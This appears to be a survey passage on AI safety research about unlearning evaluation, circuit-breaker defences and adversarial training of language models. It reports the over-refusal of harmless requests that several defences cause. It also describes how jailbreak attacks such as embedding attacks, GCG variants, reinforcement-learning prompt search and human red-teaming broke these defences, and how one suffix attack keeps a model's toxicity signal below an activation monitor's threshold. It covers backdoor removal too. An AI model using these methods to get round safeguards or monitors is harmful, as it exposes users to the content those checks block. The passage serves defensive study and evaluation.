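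Schwinn and colleagues used targets that did not contain the answers, but they did not run the same attack on a model that had never seen the material as a control. Chen and colleagues attacked such a model, but used the answers as targets. The control would be hard to build for Harry Potter because the books are discussed all over the web. For TOFU, it would only require running Schwinn and colleagues' attack on an ordinary Llama 2. If ROUGE-1 also rose there, some of the apparent recovery would reflect phrasing rather than retained knowledge.

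The objection that an attack may supply the answers itself applies less to the RMU results. Projection only removes components of the activations, and the directions it removes were computed from averages over other questions, so they can't encode the answers to 1,273 test questions. The text prefix was optimised on only six questions. Deleting weights and fine-tuning on unrelated examples don't supply the answers either.

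*Measure, Don't Optimize* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined 398 publicly available models that had unlearned a tenth of TOFU by one of eight methods. The control was TOFU's reference model, which was trained only on the retain set and so had never seen the forgotten authors. In relearning tests on a sample of the 398, Song and colleagues fine-tuned each model on some of the forgotten authors and tested it on others. They fine-tuned and tested the reference model in the same way, and counted only recovery beyond what it showed.

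Before any fine-tuning, they also measured how much each model still held internally, with a refined form of multi-layer decoding. Instead of passing a middle layer's activation straight to the language-model head, they first multiply it by a matrix that approximates the average effect of the remaining layers. A question counts as accessible if part of the author's name appears among the ten likeliest tokens at any of the layers and positions they check, although the model doesn't say the name. If A is the share of accessible questions, the score is

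(A_unlearned − A_reference) / (A_original − A_reference)

A score of 0 means the model resembles one that never saw the authors, and 1 means internal access is as high as before unlearning. The median score was 0.69. Access was higher than in the reference model for 85% of the unlearned models, and significantly higher for 73%.

Scores varied widely by unlearning method. One version of training models to answer "I don't know" gave a median score of 1.00, so it changed their replies without reducing access to the knowledge at all. NPO models had a median of 0.00, and only 26% scored significantly above the reference. RMU models had a median of 0.88, even though plain layer-by-layer reading had found almost nothing in Łucki and colleagues' RMU model. The tasks differ, but the refined method probably works better on disturbed activations.

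Models with higher scores recovered faster and further after fine-tuning, although the score could not predict which facts would return. *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (2026) likewise reports a strong correlation between knowledge left in a model's representations and the success of later attacks. However, when Song and colleagues trained models directly to lower the score, it fell, but the knowledge remained and recovery after fine-tuning increased.

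### Which models resist when the weights stay fixed

*REBEL* (2026) argues that if a model has truly forgotten something, no attacker who can only write prompts should be able to recover it reliably. But a model that withstands such attackers may still have the knowledge, as RMU shows. Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*, tested eight unlearning methods on WMDP's biology questions with reworded prompts. They turned questions into poems or conversations, translated them, replaced technical terms, and put irrelevant text in front.

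RMU, PB&J and representation rerouting (the circuit-breaker method) withstood all of this while keeping the model's general abilities intact. Four other methods also withstood it, but their models had lost general ability, which may partly explain why they did. Only ELM (Erasure of Language Memory) failed. Adding irrelevant Hindi text before the question raised the ELM model's accuracy from around 30% to 57.3%, compared with 66.5% for the original model. With the Hindi text, the right answer also became readable from the ELM model's activations.

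Jang and colleagues describe RMU's result as robust removal, but Łucki and colleagues had already recovered 53.9% from an RMU model with an optimised text prefix. The results differ because RMU holds up well against questions reworded by hand, which are only a tiny part of what an attacker can type, and an optimised search can find prompts outside that part.

A model can also withstand attacks because unlearning has broken it. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026) classify the outcomes of unlearning by whether the damage spreads to knowledge the model should have kept and whether brief fine-tuning undoes it. They tested several unlearning methods on two models, of 6 and 7 billion parameters, with up to 100 successive deletion requests. The damage was mostly limited and easy to reverse after a single request, but after many, performance often collapsed on both the forget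 and retain sets.

In some of these collapsed models, fine-tuning restored both. Prompt attacks, jailbreaks, worked examples in the prompt and storing the weights at lower precision failed to bring the knowledge back. Xu and colleagues think this is because such attacks change the weights little or not at all, and so can't repair the damaged representations. When an attack that leaves the weights fixed fails, it is therefore weak evidence that the knowledge was removed, particularly if the model has become worse at everything else.

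Fine-tuning can overstate how much knowledge remains, because training on the forget set may teach the material again. Xu and colleagues found that this data restored performance fastest, but that retain-set or unrelated data also restored it, more slowly. They found one case of targeted forgetting that seemed irreversible, an outcome they describe as exceptionally hard to achieve.

Sometimes the unlearning method itself reveals the answer. In *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Hu, Tian and colleagues (2026) invented 400 people, each with a year of birth, blood type, postcode and social insurance number. They trained a model to memorise these details, then used five methods to make it forget some of them.

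Suppose a model is trained to forget that someone's blood type is AB+. There are eight blood types, and a model that was never trained on the record would spread its probability over all of them. Gradient ascent pushes the probability of AB+ far below that of the other seven, so the least likely type is the right one. Hu and colleagues recover longer strings the same way. At each position, they consider only characters that could belong to the answer and take the least likely one.

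After gradient ascent with a KL penalty, the model typically answered questions about postcodes with nonsense. Picking the least likely letters and digits recovered up to 97% of the forgotten postcodes. Guessing can't explain this, because the postcodes have six characters, alternating letters and digits, which allows about 17.6 million combinations. The attack also uses no optimised vectors and no further training, so the postcodes must have come from the weights.

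Storing the weights at lower precision had recovered unlearned material on other benchmarks, but it recovered little from these models, so a tester who tried only that would have concluded that the unlearning had worked.

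## The circuit-breaker defence and its re-evaluation

Activation attacks work because a model's internal response to harmful requests is fairly easy to find and change. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, June 2024) used the same fact for defence. Its method, representation rerouting, trains a model so that the model's activations stop being useful when it processes or writes harmful text.

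The method responds to two weaknesses in earlier defences. After refusal training, a model can still complete a harmful answer if an attacker gets it past the opening. Adversarial training often protects a model mainly against the attack used in training. For example, GCG succeeded on only 7.8% of requests against a Mistral model trained to resist it, but PAIR, in which a second language model keeps rewriting the prompt, succeeded on 59.9%.

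### Two losses and a changing balance

Representation rerouting uses two sets of text. The circuit-breaker set contains harmful requests and answers. Zou and colleagues generated these with an uncensored model and removed any that closely resembled the HarmBench requests used for testing. The retain set contains ordinary conversations and harmless requests that sound dangerous.

Llama 3 already refuses most harmful requests, so Zou and colleagues adjusted its training data. They added refusals to the retain set to preserve this behaviour. They also put harmful answers without the matching requests in the circuit-breaker set, so that training acts on the activations that occur once refusal has failed.

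Let h₀ be the original model's activation for a piece of text and h the activation of the model in training. The rerouting loss applies to the harmful text:

L_reroute = max(0, cos(h, h₀)), where cos(h, h₀) = h · h₀ / (‖h‖ ‖h₀‖)

The retain loss applies to the other text:

L_retain = ‖h − h₀‖

If h₀ is (3, 4), an activation of (4, 3) has a cosine similarity of 0.96 to it, so the rerouting loss is high. At (4, −3) the two are perpendicular and the loss is zero. The loss is also zero at (−3, −4), which points the opposite way, because the loss takes the maximum of zero and the cosine similarity. Training therefore doesn't push the similarity below zero.

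RMU pushes the activations for every forbidden token towards the same random vector, which an attacker can then project out. Rerouting has no shared target, because any of the thousands of directions perpendicular to the original activation h₀ satisfies its loss, and h₀ differs from token to token. Zou and colleagues also tried a loss like RMU's, but training failed to converge.

The total loss changes its balance over T training steps:

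L = α(1 − t/2T) · L_reroute + α(t/2T) · L_retain

For Llama 3, α was 10 and T was 150. During training, the weight of the rerouting loss falls from almost 10 to 5, while the weight of the retain loss rises from near zero to 5. Halfway through, the weights are 7.5 and 2.5. Training therefore disrupts the harmful activations first and then increasingly protects the others. It targets layers 10 and 20 and adjusts only small matrices added to the model. Training took 20 minutes on one graphics processor.

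Zou and colleagues checked the effect of circuit breakers by prefilling the start of a harmful answer. From layer 10 onwards, the activations moved sharply away from their original directions before the model had written anything itself. The activation vectors also often grew much longer. A model in this state tends to produce gibberish.

### The case for a defence against any attack

Zou and colleagues argue that the defence should work against any attack, because every input that elicits harmful text must lead the model through the internal states that produce it. A defender who disrupts those states therefore needs to cover the harmful outputs rather than every prompt that might elicit them. An attacker also has to keep control for the whole reply, which gives the defence many chances to interrupt.

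They tested this on HarmBench, counting one reply per request and checking the judge model's verdicts by hand:

| Attack | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 8B, rerouted | Mistral 7B | Mistral 7B, rerouted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.4% | 1.2% | 57.8% | 4.9% |
| PAIR | 18.7% | 7.5% | 69.5% | 23.3% |
| GCG | 44.5% | 2.5% | 88.7% | 11.2% |
| Prefilling | 84.9% | 3.3% | 95.0% | 4.9% |
| Embedding attack | 80.4% | 9.6% | 92.1% | 15.7% |
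| Activation steering | 91.2% | 8.7% | 73.7% | 6.2% |

The steering attack adds a direction computed from pairs of harmful and harmless prompts to the activations at ten layers. The defence lowered Llama 3's average score on six standard tests only slightly, from 68.8 to 68.3, but the model also refused 6.2% of harmless requests from real conversations, up from 2.2%. Prefilling succeeded far less often on both models, which suggests that rerouting extends protection well beyond the first few tokens.

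Circuit-breaker training disrupts the activations that harmful text produces under ordinary inputs, but an optimised input may reach other activations that also lead to a harmful answer. Zou and colleagues also found that coverage of harmful outputs was incomplete when they trained on one category of harm at a time. Protection was strong within that category, but elsewhere it depended on how similar the other harms were. Training on cybercrime alone carried over less well than training on broader categories.

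The circuit-breaker paper also tested a defence that leaves the model unchanged and trains a small classifier on its activations to stop replies that look harmful. On Mistral, this cut the embedding attack's success rate to 13.0%, slightly below rerouting's 15.7%, but the attack was not optimised against the classifier. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) describes an attack that is optimised against another defence that monitors activations. It modifies GCG to find a suffix that keeps the model's signal for toxic content below the detector's threshold, so the detector misses the jailbreak.

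### Three changes to the embedding attack

In July 2024, Leo Schwinn and Simon Geisler re-ran the embedding attack on the two published rerouted models. Both researchers had worked on continuous attacks before, Schwinn on *Soft Prompt Threats* and Geisler on the projected-gradient attack. They changed the attack in three ways and did no further tuning.

Schwinn and Geisler first changed the optimiser. Zou and colleagues had used plain gradient descent, which moves each number in proportion to its gradient. Schwinn and Geisler found that the attack was very sensitive to the step size and switched to the signed update from *Soft Prompt Threats*, which uses only the sign of each gradient and ignores its size. This matters if a defence changes the size of the gradients, as rerouting plausibly could, since it often sharply increases the length of activations.

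The second change was to start the optimisation from the embeddings of a meaningful text. The third was to generate 20 replies per request and count the attack as successful if any was harmful.

| Embedding attack | Llama 3 8B, rerouted | Mistral 7B, rerouted |
|---|---|---|
| Original version | 9.6% | 15.7% |
| Signed gradients and new starting text | 51.7% | 57.2% |
| The same, any of 20 replies | 100% | 100% |

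Schwinn and Geisler report only the combined effect of the first two changes, which raised the attack's success rate on Llama 3 more than fivefold without additional computation. This is the clearest evidence that the original test overestimated the defence, because the model, the number of replies and the kind of access stayed the same.

The rise from 51.7% to 100% comes from the looser count. Like the cumulative rate in *Soft Prompt Threats*, the 100% figure measures what an attacker with a private copy of the model can obtain, not how often a given reply is harmful. It isn't comparable with the original 9.6%, because that test allowed only one reply.

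Counting any success also gives the judge 20 chances to produce a false positive, but Schwinn and Geisler checked its verdicts by hand, which makes it less likely that such errors explain the result. The attack also reached 100% on the undefended models, so the measure cannot distinguish them from the defended ones, even if the defence makes harmful replies rarer or slower to find.

### Why a low figure suggests a weak attack

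Image researchers had faced this problem years earlier. If an attacker may change a picture without limit, they can replace a photograph of a cat with one of a dog, and any working classifier will label it "dog". An unlimited attack on a classifier can therefore always succeed. If the measured success rate is below 100%, the attack has missed solutions that exist.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, list this as one of five signs of gradient masking, in which a defence leaves an attacker without useful gradients. The model still has inputs that defeat it, but gradient descent can't find them. The other signs are:

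- A single-step attack beats one that takes many steps.
- An attack without access to the model's internals beats one with full access.
- Random sampling finds successful inputs where gradients do not.
- A larger limit on the perturbation doesn't raise the success rate.

They examined nine defences accepted at a leading machine-learning conference in 2018 and found that seven relied on this effect. They broke six of the seven completely and the other partly, while staying within the limits specified for each defence. Some defences processed the image with a step that has no usable gradient. The attack ran this step normally but computed the gradient as if the step had left the image unchanged. PEZ uses a similar shortcut for tokens.

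The same check later showed that AI-Guardian, another image defence, had been poorly tested. According to *A LLM Assisted Exploitation of AI-Guardian* (2023), the defence's own evaluation had reported attack success rates below 15% where an attack should eventually have reached 100%. A better attack then made the model choose the attacker's label for 92% of images and reduced its accuracy to zero.

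The original embedding attack on circuit breakers had no limit on the size of its vectors, so its 9.6% success rate should have raised the same suspicion. The results for the undefended Llama 3 model were also a warning, because the embedding attack succeeded on 80.4% of requests, less than the 84.9% for prefilling a stock opening, which requires no optimisation. The attack was therefore weak even without the defence, so poor tuning is at least part of the explanation. Schwinn and Geisler's figures don't establish how much gradient masking contributed.

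A low success rate for an unbounded attack is weaker evidence that a better attack exists when the target is a language model rather than an image classifier. An attacker can always give a classifier a picture of the target class, but nothing guarantees that some vector will make a language model write a useful harmful answer. The model might never have learned the answer, or a defence might have destroyed its ability to give it. An attacker could write the answer into the vectors only if they already knew it. A low success rate for an unbounded embedding attack is therefore a reason to try a better attack but does not prove that one exists, although one did exist for the circuit-breaker defence.

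*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) recommends that researchers who test unbounded attacks report the size of the change needed instead of the success rate. For circuit breakers, that would mean measuring how far an attack had to move the vectors before the model complied. This could show a benefit from the defence even if the success rate were 100% with and without it.

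Zou and colleagues also applied rerouting to a model that accepts images and attacked it with pixel changes of at most 32/255, about an eighth of the full range. The attack's success rate fell from 91.0% to 14.3%. A bounded attack doesn't have to reach 100%, so the lower figure could reflect real robustness. One way to check would be to raise the limit and see whether the success rate rises with it.

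### Who could carry out the attack

Before the re-evaluation, Zou and colleagues described the embedding attack as "an unrealistically strong threat model for LLMs" in the caption to their results. Schwinn and Geisler likewise consider it unrealistic for closed models, whose users can send only text. Carlini and colleagues advise critics to test a defence under the conditions for which its designers claim protection. An attack outside those conditions may be informative, but it doesn't refute the designers' claim.

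The re-evaluation passes that test, because Zou and colleagues cite their results on embedding and activation attacks as evidence that the defence holds under worst-case assumptions. The threat is also realistic for the rerouted Llama 3 and Mistral models, which they published, so anyone can feed these vectors in directly or fine-tune the weights. It is unrealistic for Cygnet, a version of Llama 3 that combines circuit breakers with other methods, because their company, Gray Swan, offered it only through an API.

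The embedding results do not show whether rerouting protects against text attacks. If it does, it could be worthwhile for a company that hosts its own model, even if it fails completely once someone has the weights. Later researchers tested this protection directly.

### Text attacks designed for the defence

GCG and the original embedding attack both optimise for a stock affirmative opening. In *Breaking Circuit Breakers*, a 2024 post, Thompson and Sklar tried GCG with other openings and succeeded with one that began with the first item of a numbered answer, having tried only three others. A commenter objected that they had chosen and tested the opening on the same single request, so the result was weak evidence of how much harder the defence makes an attacker's work.

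Their second attack used the model's activations to choose the words of the prompt. They made a more toxic copy of the model, then searched for text that would give the original model activations similar to the copy's. This broke the defended model easily, even when they required the text to be fluent. The result is consistent with the gap in the case for circuit breakers, since the attack searches for text that produces harmful internal states rather than a particular opening to the response.

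Thompson and Sklar also suspected that some of the protection came from the model refusing more readily. *Breaking Circuit Breakers* reports that the rerouted model refused a request to help someone with Covid get treatment "without breaking the law". The model also refused far more often than other models on OR-Bench, a set of harmless requests worded to sound suspicious. On ordinary conversations, Thompson and Sklar measured refusal rates similar to those Zou and colleagues had reported. They still called the defence a major step forward.

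Geisler and colleagues attacked the rerouted Llama 3 model using GCG with their REINFORCE objective, which rewards harmful replies however they begin. The attack success rate was 23%, up from 2% with the affirmative target. On the undefended model, the same change raised the rate from 35% to 73%, so the defence still prevented about two thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded.

They also report a 50% success rate, but only on requests that the attack had already broken on the undefended model, using that model's harmful replies as starting targets. This subset contains about 146 of the 200 requests, so the successes make up about 36% of the whole set. In a separate experiment with openings chosen to suit the model, the standard objective succeeded on 14% of requests and REINFORCE on 50%. Many of the replies began to stutter towards the end, which makes their practical value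 doubtful.

People without access to the weights did better than these algorithms. Li, Han and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, hired experienced red-teamers, who try to break a model's safeguards by hand. Each had up to 30 minutes per request and could hold a conversation of any length. Up to three people tried each request. A jailbreak counted as successful only if both a human reviewer and GPT-4o confirmed it.

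| Defence on Llama 3 8B | Any of six automated attacks | Human red-teamers |
|---|---|---|
| Representation rerouting | 8.3% | 51.7% |
| Latent adversarial training | 10.0% | 75.4% |
| DeRTa (refusal training throughout the reply) | 68.3% | 87.9% |
| Cygnet | 0% | 70.4% |

The rate for human attacks on rerouting happens to match Schwinn and Geisler's 51.7%, but the two experiments are unrelated. Cygnet's result against automated attacks comes from Zou and colleagues and may have used a different system prompt. Even so, Cygnet resisted automated attacks better than plain rerouting did but resisted human attackers less well, so the automated tests were a poor guide to how the defences would perform against people.

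Red-teamers found that certain words made the rerouted model produce gibberish, after which they could not recover the conversation. They avoided this by defining harmless substitutes for those words and using them to ask the question. A successful attack took 13.9 minutes on average.

Li and colleagues warn against comparing the human and automated rates directly, because the human attackers had several turns and could change the temperature. Zou and colleagues had limited their claim to single-turn conversations. Of the four defences, the one based on rerouting held up best against human attackers, but without human results for the undefended model, it is impossible to tell how much protection rerouting gave.

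Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, then reached a 100% attack success rate on HarmBench with text alone. They consider gradient-based text attacks still unreliable, so they used reinforcement learning, training a language model to propose better prompts based on scores of how well its earlier ones worked. They checked the successful attacks by hand to make sure none merely exploited the scoring. The study broke twelve defences, most of them on more than 90% of attempts.

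Nasr and colleagues group circuit breakers with defences trained on existing attacks, and say they failed because such training generalises poorly. That explanation doesn't quite fit, because rerouting trains on harmful text without any attack. They also gave the attacker a large amount of computation, because they were testing whether a defence can be broken, not how much effort it takes. Their result therefore refutes the claim that rerouting works against every attack, but it doesn't rule out the narrower claim that rerouting makes text attacks need more computation.

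## Training models against embedding attacks

Adversarial training runs an attack during training and teaches the model to refuse despite it. Text attacks such as GCG are very slow for this purpose, whereas an embedding attack needs only a few gradient steps. If training a model to withstand perturbed embeddings also helped it withstand hostile text, developers could train on embedding attacks and gain protection against text attacks.

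In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) trained five chat models with 2 to 7 billion parameters against embedding attacks. Like FreeLB and the other training methods for text classifiers, their method runs an attack in an inner loop and updates the model's weights in an outer loop.

### A small ball around each token

The inner attack adds a vector δᵢ to the embedding of every token vᵢ in a forbidden request:

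E(vᵢ) + δᵢ, with ‖δᵢ‖₂ ≤ ε

Each perturbed embedding stays within a distance ε of the original. Ten signed-gradient steps push the embeddings towards a particular harmful continuation ŷ. For the 7-billion-parameter models, ε was 5% to 7.5% of the average embedding length. That is almost certainly less than the distance between any two words' embeddings, so the attack never turns one word into another. It was therefore far from obvious that the training would help against text attacks.

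In the first of their two methods, continuous adversarial training (CAT), the outer loop minimises

−log p(y | x + δ) + log p(ŷ | x + δ) − log p(yᵤ | xᵤ)

with a weight on each term. The first term makes a fixed refusal y, "Sorry, I can't do that", more likely under attack. The second makes the harmful continuation less likely. The third is the usual training loss on ordinary conversations (xᵤ, yᵤ), which make up seven of every eight examples and keep the model from refusing everything. The second term has no lower limit, the same problem that gradient ascent has in unlearning, so Xhonneux and colleagues nearly switch off each of the first two terms once it falls below a threshold.

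The second method, continuous adversarial preference optimisation (CAPO), needs no ordinary conversations. It compares the model with a frozen copy p₀ of the original:

h = log [p(y | x + δ) / p₀(y | x)] − log [p(ŷ | x + δ) / p₀(ŷ | x)]

and minimises (h − 1/(2β))². With β = 0.25, the target for h is 2. The model reaches it when the odds of refusal over compliance, under attack, are about 7.4 times (e²) the original model's odds without an attack. Going further raises the loss again, which discourages blanket refusal. The frozen copy always receives the unperturbed request, because training became unstable when it received the perturbed one.

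CAPO and CAT take far less computation than R2D2, a method introduced in HarmBench that trains models on GCG suffixes. One R2D2 attack takes 2,570 forward and backward passes, while one continuous attack takes 20. Over a whole training run, R2D2 took about 166 million passes, about 300 times as many as CAPO (553,000) and 700 times as many as CAT (234,000).

### Results on text attacks

Xhonneux and colleagues attacked the trained models with GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR on 40 HarmBench requests, so each request counts for 2.5 percentage points. "Harmless answered" is the share of 40 simple requests, such as "Tell me a story", that the model did not refuse. MT-Bench rates the quality of replies out of 10.

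| Model | Training | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR | Harmless answered | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | None | 25% | 12.5% | 40% | 97.5% | 8.14 |
| Phi-3-mini | CAT | 5% | 2.5% | 40% | 65% | 7.39 |
| Phi-3-mini | CAPO | 0% | 0% | 0% | 90% | 7.53 |
| Gemma 2B | None | 70% | 12.5% | 27.5% | 100% | 5.76 |
| Gemma 2B | CAT | 5% | 5% | 15% | 100% | 4.64 |
| Gemma 2B | CAPO | 17.5% | 5% | 12.5% | 100% | 4.58 |
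| Mistral 7B | None | 87.5% | 65% | 90% | 100% | 6.74 |
| Mistral 7B | CAT | 17.5% | 0% | 77.5% | 100% | 5.81 |
| Zephyr 7B | None | 75% | 60% | 87.5% | 100% | 7.28 |
| Zephyr 7B | CAT | 5% | 0% | 10% | 99% | 5.51 |
| Zephyr 7B | R2D2 | 0% | 0% | 60% | 42.5% | 5.74 |
| Llama 2 7B | None | 42.5% | 10% | 0% | 97.5% | 6.27 |
| Llama 2 7B | CAT | 5% | 0% | 0% | 95% | 6.04 |

(The paper's results table labels the trained Zephyr model as CAPO, but the text and the listed settings describe CAT.)

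GCG's success rate fell sharply on every model, although none of them had trained on a GCG prompt. The perturbations caused the drop, since the same fine-tuning without them lowered GCG's success rate on Gemma by only 2.5 points, while fine-tuning with a single-step perturbation lowered it by 62.5. However, CAT did not change PAIR's success rate on Phi-3-mini, and PAIR still succeeded against Mistral on 77.5% of requests.

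Among versions of Gemma trained with different settings, loss under a continuous attack also correlated almost perfectly with loss under GCG (r = 0.99). However, the reported p-value of 0.0075 is what this correlation would give with only four models.

The training protects an open-weight model only against people who send it text, not against attackers who hold the weights. When Xhonneux and colleagues removed the limit ε, the embedding attack drove the loss to about zero on every trained model. The attack's success also suggests that the training had not merely hidden the gradients.

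### The cost in refusals

MMLU scores fell by less than four points on every model. But researchers usually run MMLU without the chat template, the formatting that marks a text as a conversation, and adversarially trained models refuse mostly when text is formatted that way. With the template, the model trained with R2D2 refused 308 of 5,700 MMLU questions and the CAT version of Zephyr refused 217.

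The model trained with R2D2 had partly learned to refuse requests based on their phrasing. It refused "Tell me a story" but complied when the request began with "Could you please". The same polite phrasing also got it to comply with forbidden requests.

The problem is much worse than it appears from the 40 simple requests. *MixAT* (Dékány, Balauca and colleagues, 2025) tested Zephyr on XSTest, 250 harmless requests worded to sound alarming. The model answered 98.8% of them before CAT and 50.8% after. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (Fu and Wang, 2026) also found a large loss of quality. A judge preferred Mistral's answers to those of an older OpenAI model 91% of the time before CAT and 16% after.

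### Perturbing activations during training

Latent adversarial training perturbs the activations instead of the embeddings. Casper and colleagues (2024) used it against hidden triggers and unforeseen attacks in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*. Let f be the layers before the perturbation and g the layers after it. Training minimises

L(g(f(x) + δ), y)

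where y is the desired reply. In their version, δ makes this loss as large as possible, which steers the model away from good behaviour in no particular direction.

*Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues, 2024) instead chooses the δ that makes a specific bad reply most likely. It perturbs only the prompt positions, at four evenly spaced layers, with a separate limit on the size of the perturbation at each layer. The untargeted version did about as well as this targeted one against some attacks and much worse against others.

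On Llama 3 8B, they compared ordinary refusal training with refusal training that perturbed both embeddings and activations:

| Attack | No extra training | Refusal training | With perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Prefilling | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| GCG | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Many harmful examples in the prompt, with GCG | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0.0% |

The MMLU score fell from 63.8% to 61.3%. This comparison can't separate the effect of perturbing activations from that of perturbing embeddings. Sheshadri and colleagues did test embedding perturbations alone on Llama 2, where adding activation perturbations gave the best average robustness and took over 700 times fewer passes than R2D2. They also found that in some cases most of the successes their judge model reported may have been false, so the true success rates could be even lower.

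Their backdoor experiment tests more directly whether perturbed vectors can stand in for unknown text. A backdoor makes a model misbehave when a secret phrase appears in the prompt. Sheshadri and colleagues used DPO to try to remove backdoors from five models without including the secret phrases in the training. A reward model, which gives safer replies higher scores, then rated the models' replies to prompts containing the phrases. For the phrase "SpyL4bb", the score rose from −6.95 to −1.27 with DPO alone and to 2.78 with activation perturbations added. The other four models also improved with perturbations, including one whose backdoor DPO alone had strengthened. The perturbations evidently prepared the models for text that training never included, although the researchers knew roughly what kind of behaviour to suppress.

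The method also improved unlearning. Adding perturbations to RMU lowered accuracy on WMDP's computer-security questions from 28.4% to 24.4%, about the level of guessing. It also slowed relearning but did not prevent it.

### Text attacks that vector training misses

MixAT, the method of Dékány and colleagues, starts from a weakness of small perturbations, which stay close to the original wording. An attacker can rephrase the request completely. MixAT therefore first rewrites the request and then perturbs the embeddings of the rewritten version:

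{x′ + δ : x′ is a rewriting of x, ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε}

The rewritten requests come from PAP, an attack with 40 persuasion strategies. By default, training perturbs the rewritten request in half of the batches and the plain request in the rest. A comparison variant, DualAT, trains on rewritten requests and on perturbed plain requests, but doesn't perturb the rewritten ones.

Dékány and colleagues scored each model on 40 HarmBench requests against direct requests and six attacks, including PAP, PAIR and GCG. The column "any attack" counts a request as broken if at least one of the seven succeeded. These are the results for Zephyr:

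| Training | PAP | PAIR | GCG | Any attack | XSTest answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.5% | 97.5% | 85.0% | 100% | 98.8% |
| R2D2 (GCG text) | 65.0% | 7.5% | 0.0% | 77.5% | 33.6% |
| CAT (vectors) | 40.0% | 42.5% | 5.0% | 70.0% | 50.8% |
| PAP text only | 2.5% | 15.0% | 55.0% | 77.5% | 94.0% |
| DualAT | 2.5% | 15.0% | 10.0% | 22.5% | 47.2% |
| MixAT | 0.0% | 0.0% | 12.5% | 15.0% | 74.0% |
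| MixAT with GCG text | 0.0% | 5.0% | 2.5% | 7.5% | 56.4% |

Training Zephyr against embedding attacks protected it from GCG but not from rewritten requests, and training on rewritten requests did the reverse. Either kind of training alone was nearly useless against a determined attacker who used several methods. MixAT outperformed DualAT, which suggests that perturbing the rewritten requests helps more than just training on both kinds of attack.

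PAIR broke the CAT model more often than R2D2's model here, but Xhonneux and colleagues found the reverse, with PAIR breaking R2D2's model on 60% of requests and the CAT model on 10%. Different settings may explain the discrepancy, since PAIR's strength depends on which model rewrites the prompts and how many attempts it gets. With results this inconsistent, there is little support for the claim that training against vectors protects better against PAIR than training against GCG text.

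MixAT also worked on larger models. For Qwen2.5 32B, at least one attack succeeded on 7.5% of requests, compared with 82.5% after CAT. But the model answered only 47.2% of the harmless requests in XSTest, down from 98.8%. Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 14B also refused more than half of them after MixAT, so some of the measured robustness comes from the models refusing more often in general.

The perturbations have to be recomputed as training changes the model. When Dékány and colleagues computed all the training attacks in advance on the original model, the "any attack" rate for Llama 3 rose from 25% to 52.5%.

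### A bound for a linear transformer

Fu and Wang tried to explain why training against embedding attacks also helps against text attacks. They proved a result for a single-layer transformer with linear attention, which performs regression instead of generating text. Its "prompt" is a series of N examples, each a list of numbers xᵢ with the label yᵢ = w · xᵢ, followed by a query whose label it must predict. The inputs and the coefficients w come from normal distributions, and an embedding matrix W turns each xᵢ into Wxᵢ.

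During training, the attacker can move each example's embedding by up to ε. At test time, the attacker can move the last M inputs themselves by up to ρ. The bound on the test error is

error ≤ O( (1 + Mρ²/N²) · Σσᵢ⁴ / (σ_min⁴ + ε⁴) ) + O(1)

where the σᵢ are the singular values of the trained matrix W, which measure how much it stretches the input in different directions. Since ε is in the denominator, larger perturbations in training lower the bound.

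The proof replaces the training loss with a simpler upper bound. It also assumes particular starting weights, training in infinitely small steps and an embedding no longer than the input. The final O(1) term doesn't shrink as ε grows, and the singular values may change with ε. A smaller upper bound also doesn't guarantee a smaller error.

Fu and Wang argue that the toy model resembles a real one because looking up a token's embedding is also a matrix multiplication. But the toy model's test-time attacker makes only small changes to the input, which the linear map turns into small changes in the embedding. An attacker who types text replaces whole tokens, which moves embeddings well outside the ball used in training. The theorem therefore explains how robustness can pass from one continuous space to another, but leaves unexplained how it passes from embeddings to text.

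The bound favours an embedding matrix whose singular values are neither very large nor very small, so Fu and Wang extended CAT with a penalty on the variance of these values. The results on six models were mixed. On Llama 2, GCG's success rate fell from 23.6% to 15.6% with little change in the quality of replies. On Llama 3.1, quality dropped and the text attack BEAST succeeded more often. Quality improved greatly on Vicuna, but the new method also gave the adversarial loss a weight of 0.1 instead of CAT's 0.5, so the lower weight, rather than the penalty, may explain the gain. Making the penalty up to five times stronger changed little, which is another reason to doubt that the singular values were responsible.

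### More weight for hard examples

CAT averages the loss over all the examples in a batch, so a few requests on which the model is still easy to break can get lost among many that it already handles. WARDEN, from Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, replaces the average with

λr + (λ + κ) · log( average of exp(L / (λ + κ)) )

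where L is an example's adversarial loss, r limits how far the weights may depart from equality, κ is a constant that stabilises training, and the method adjusts λ as training proceeds. In effect, each example gets a weight proportional to exp(L / (λ + κ)). Take two examples with losses of 1 and 3. If λ + κ is 10, they get 45% and 55% of the weight, but if it is 1, they get 12% and 88%.

WARDEN leaves the attack unchanged, so it can be added to CAT, CAPO or MixAT. On Mistral, adding it lowered the average success rate across direct requests, human-written jailbreaks, AutoDAN and GCG from 44.1% to 20.6% for CAPO and from 10.0% to 5.6% for CAT. Some of the gains came with more refusals of harmless requests. On Zephyr, CAPO's average attack success rate fell from 22.6% to 12.1%, but the share of simple harmless requests answered fell from 97.5% to 47.5%.

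Zhang and colleagues did not test PAP or PAIR, the kinds of attack that CAT was weakest against in the MixAT experiments. They acknowledge that giving more weight to hard examples does not guarantee robustness to attacks very different from those used in training.

### A negative result on prompt injection

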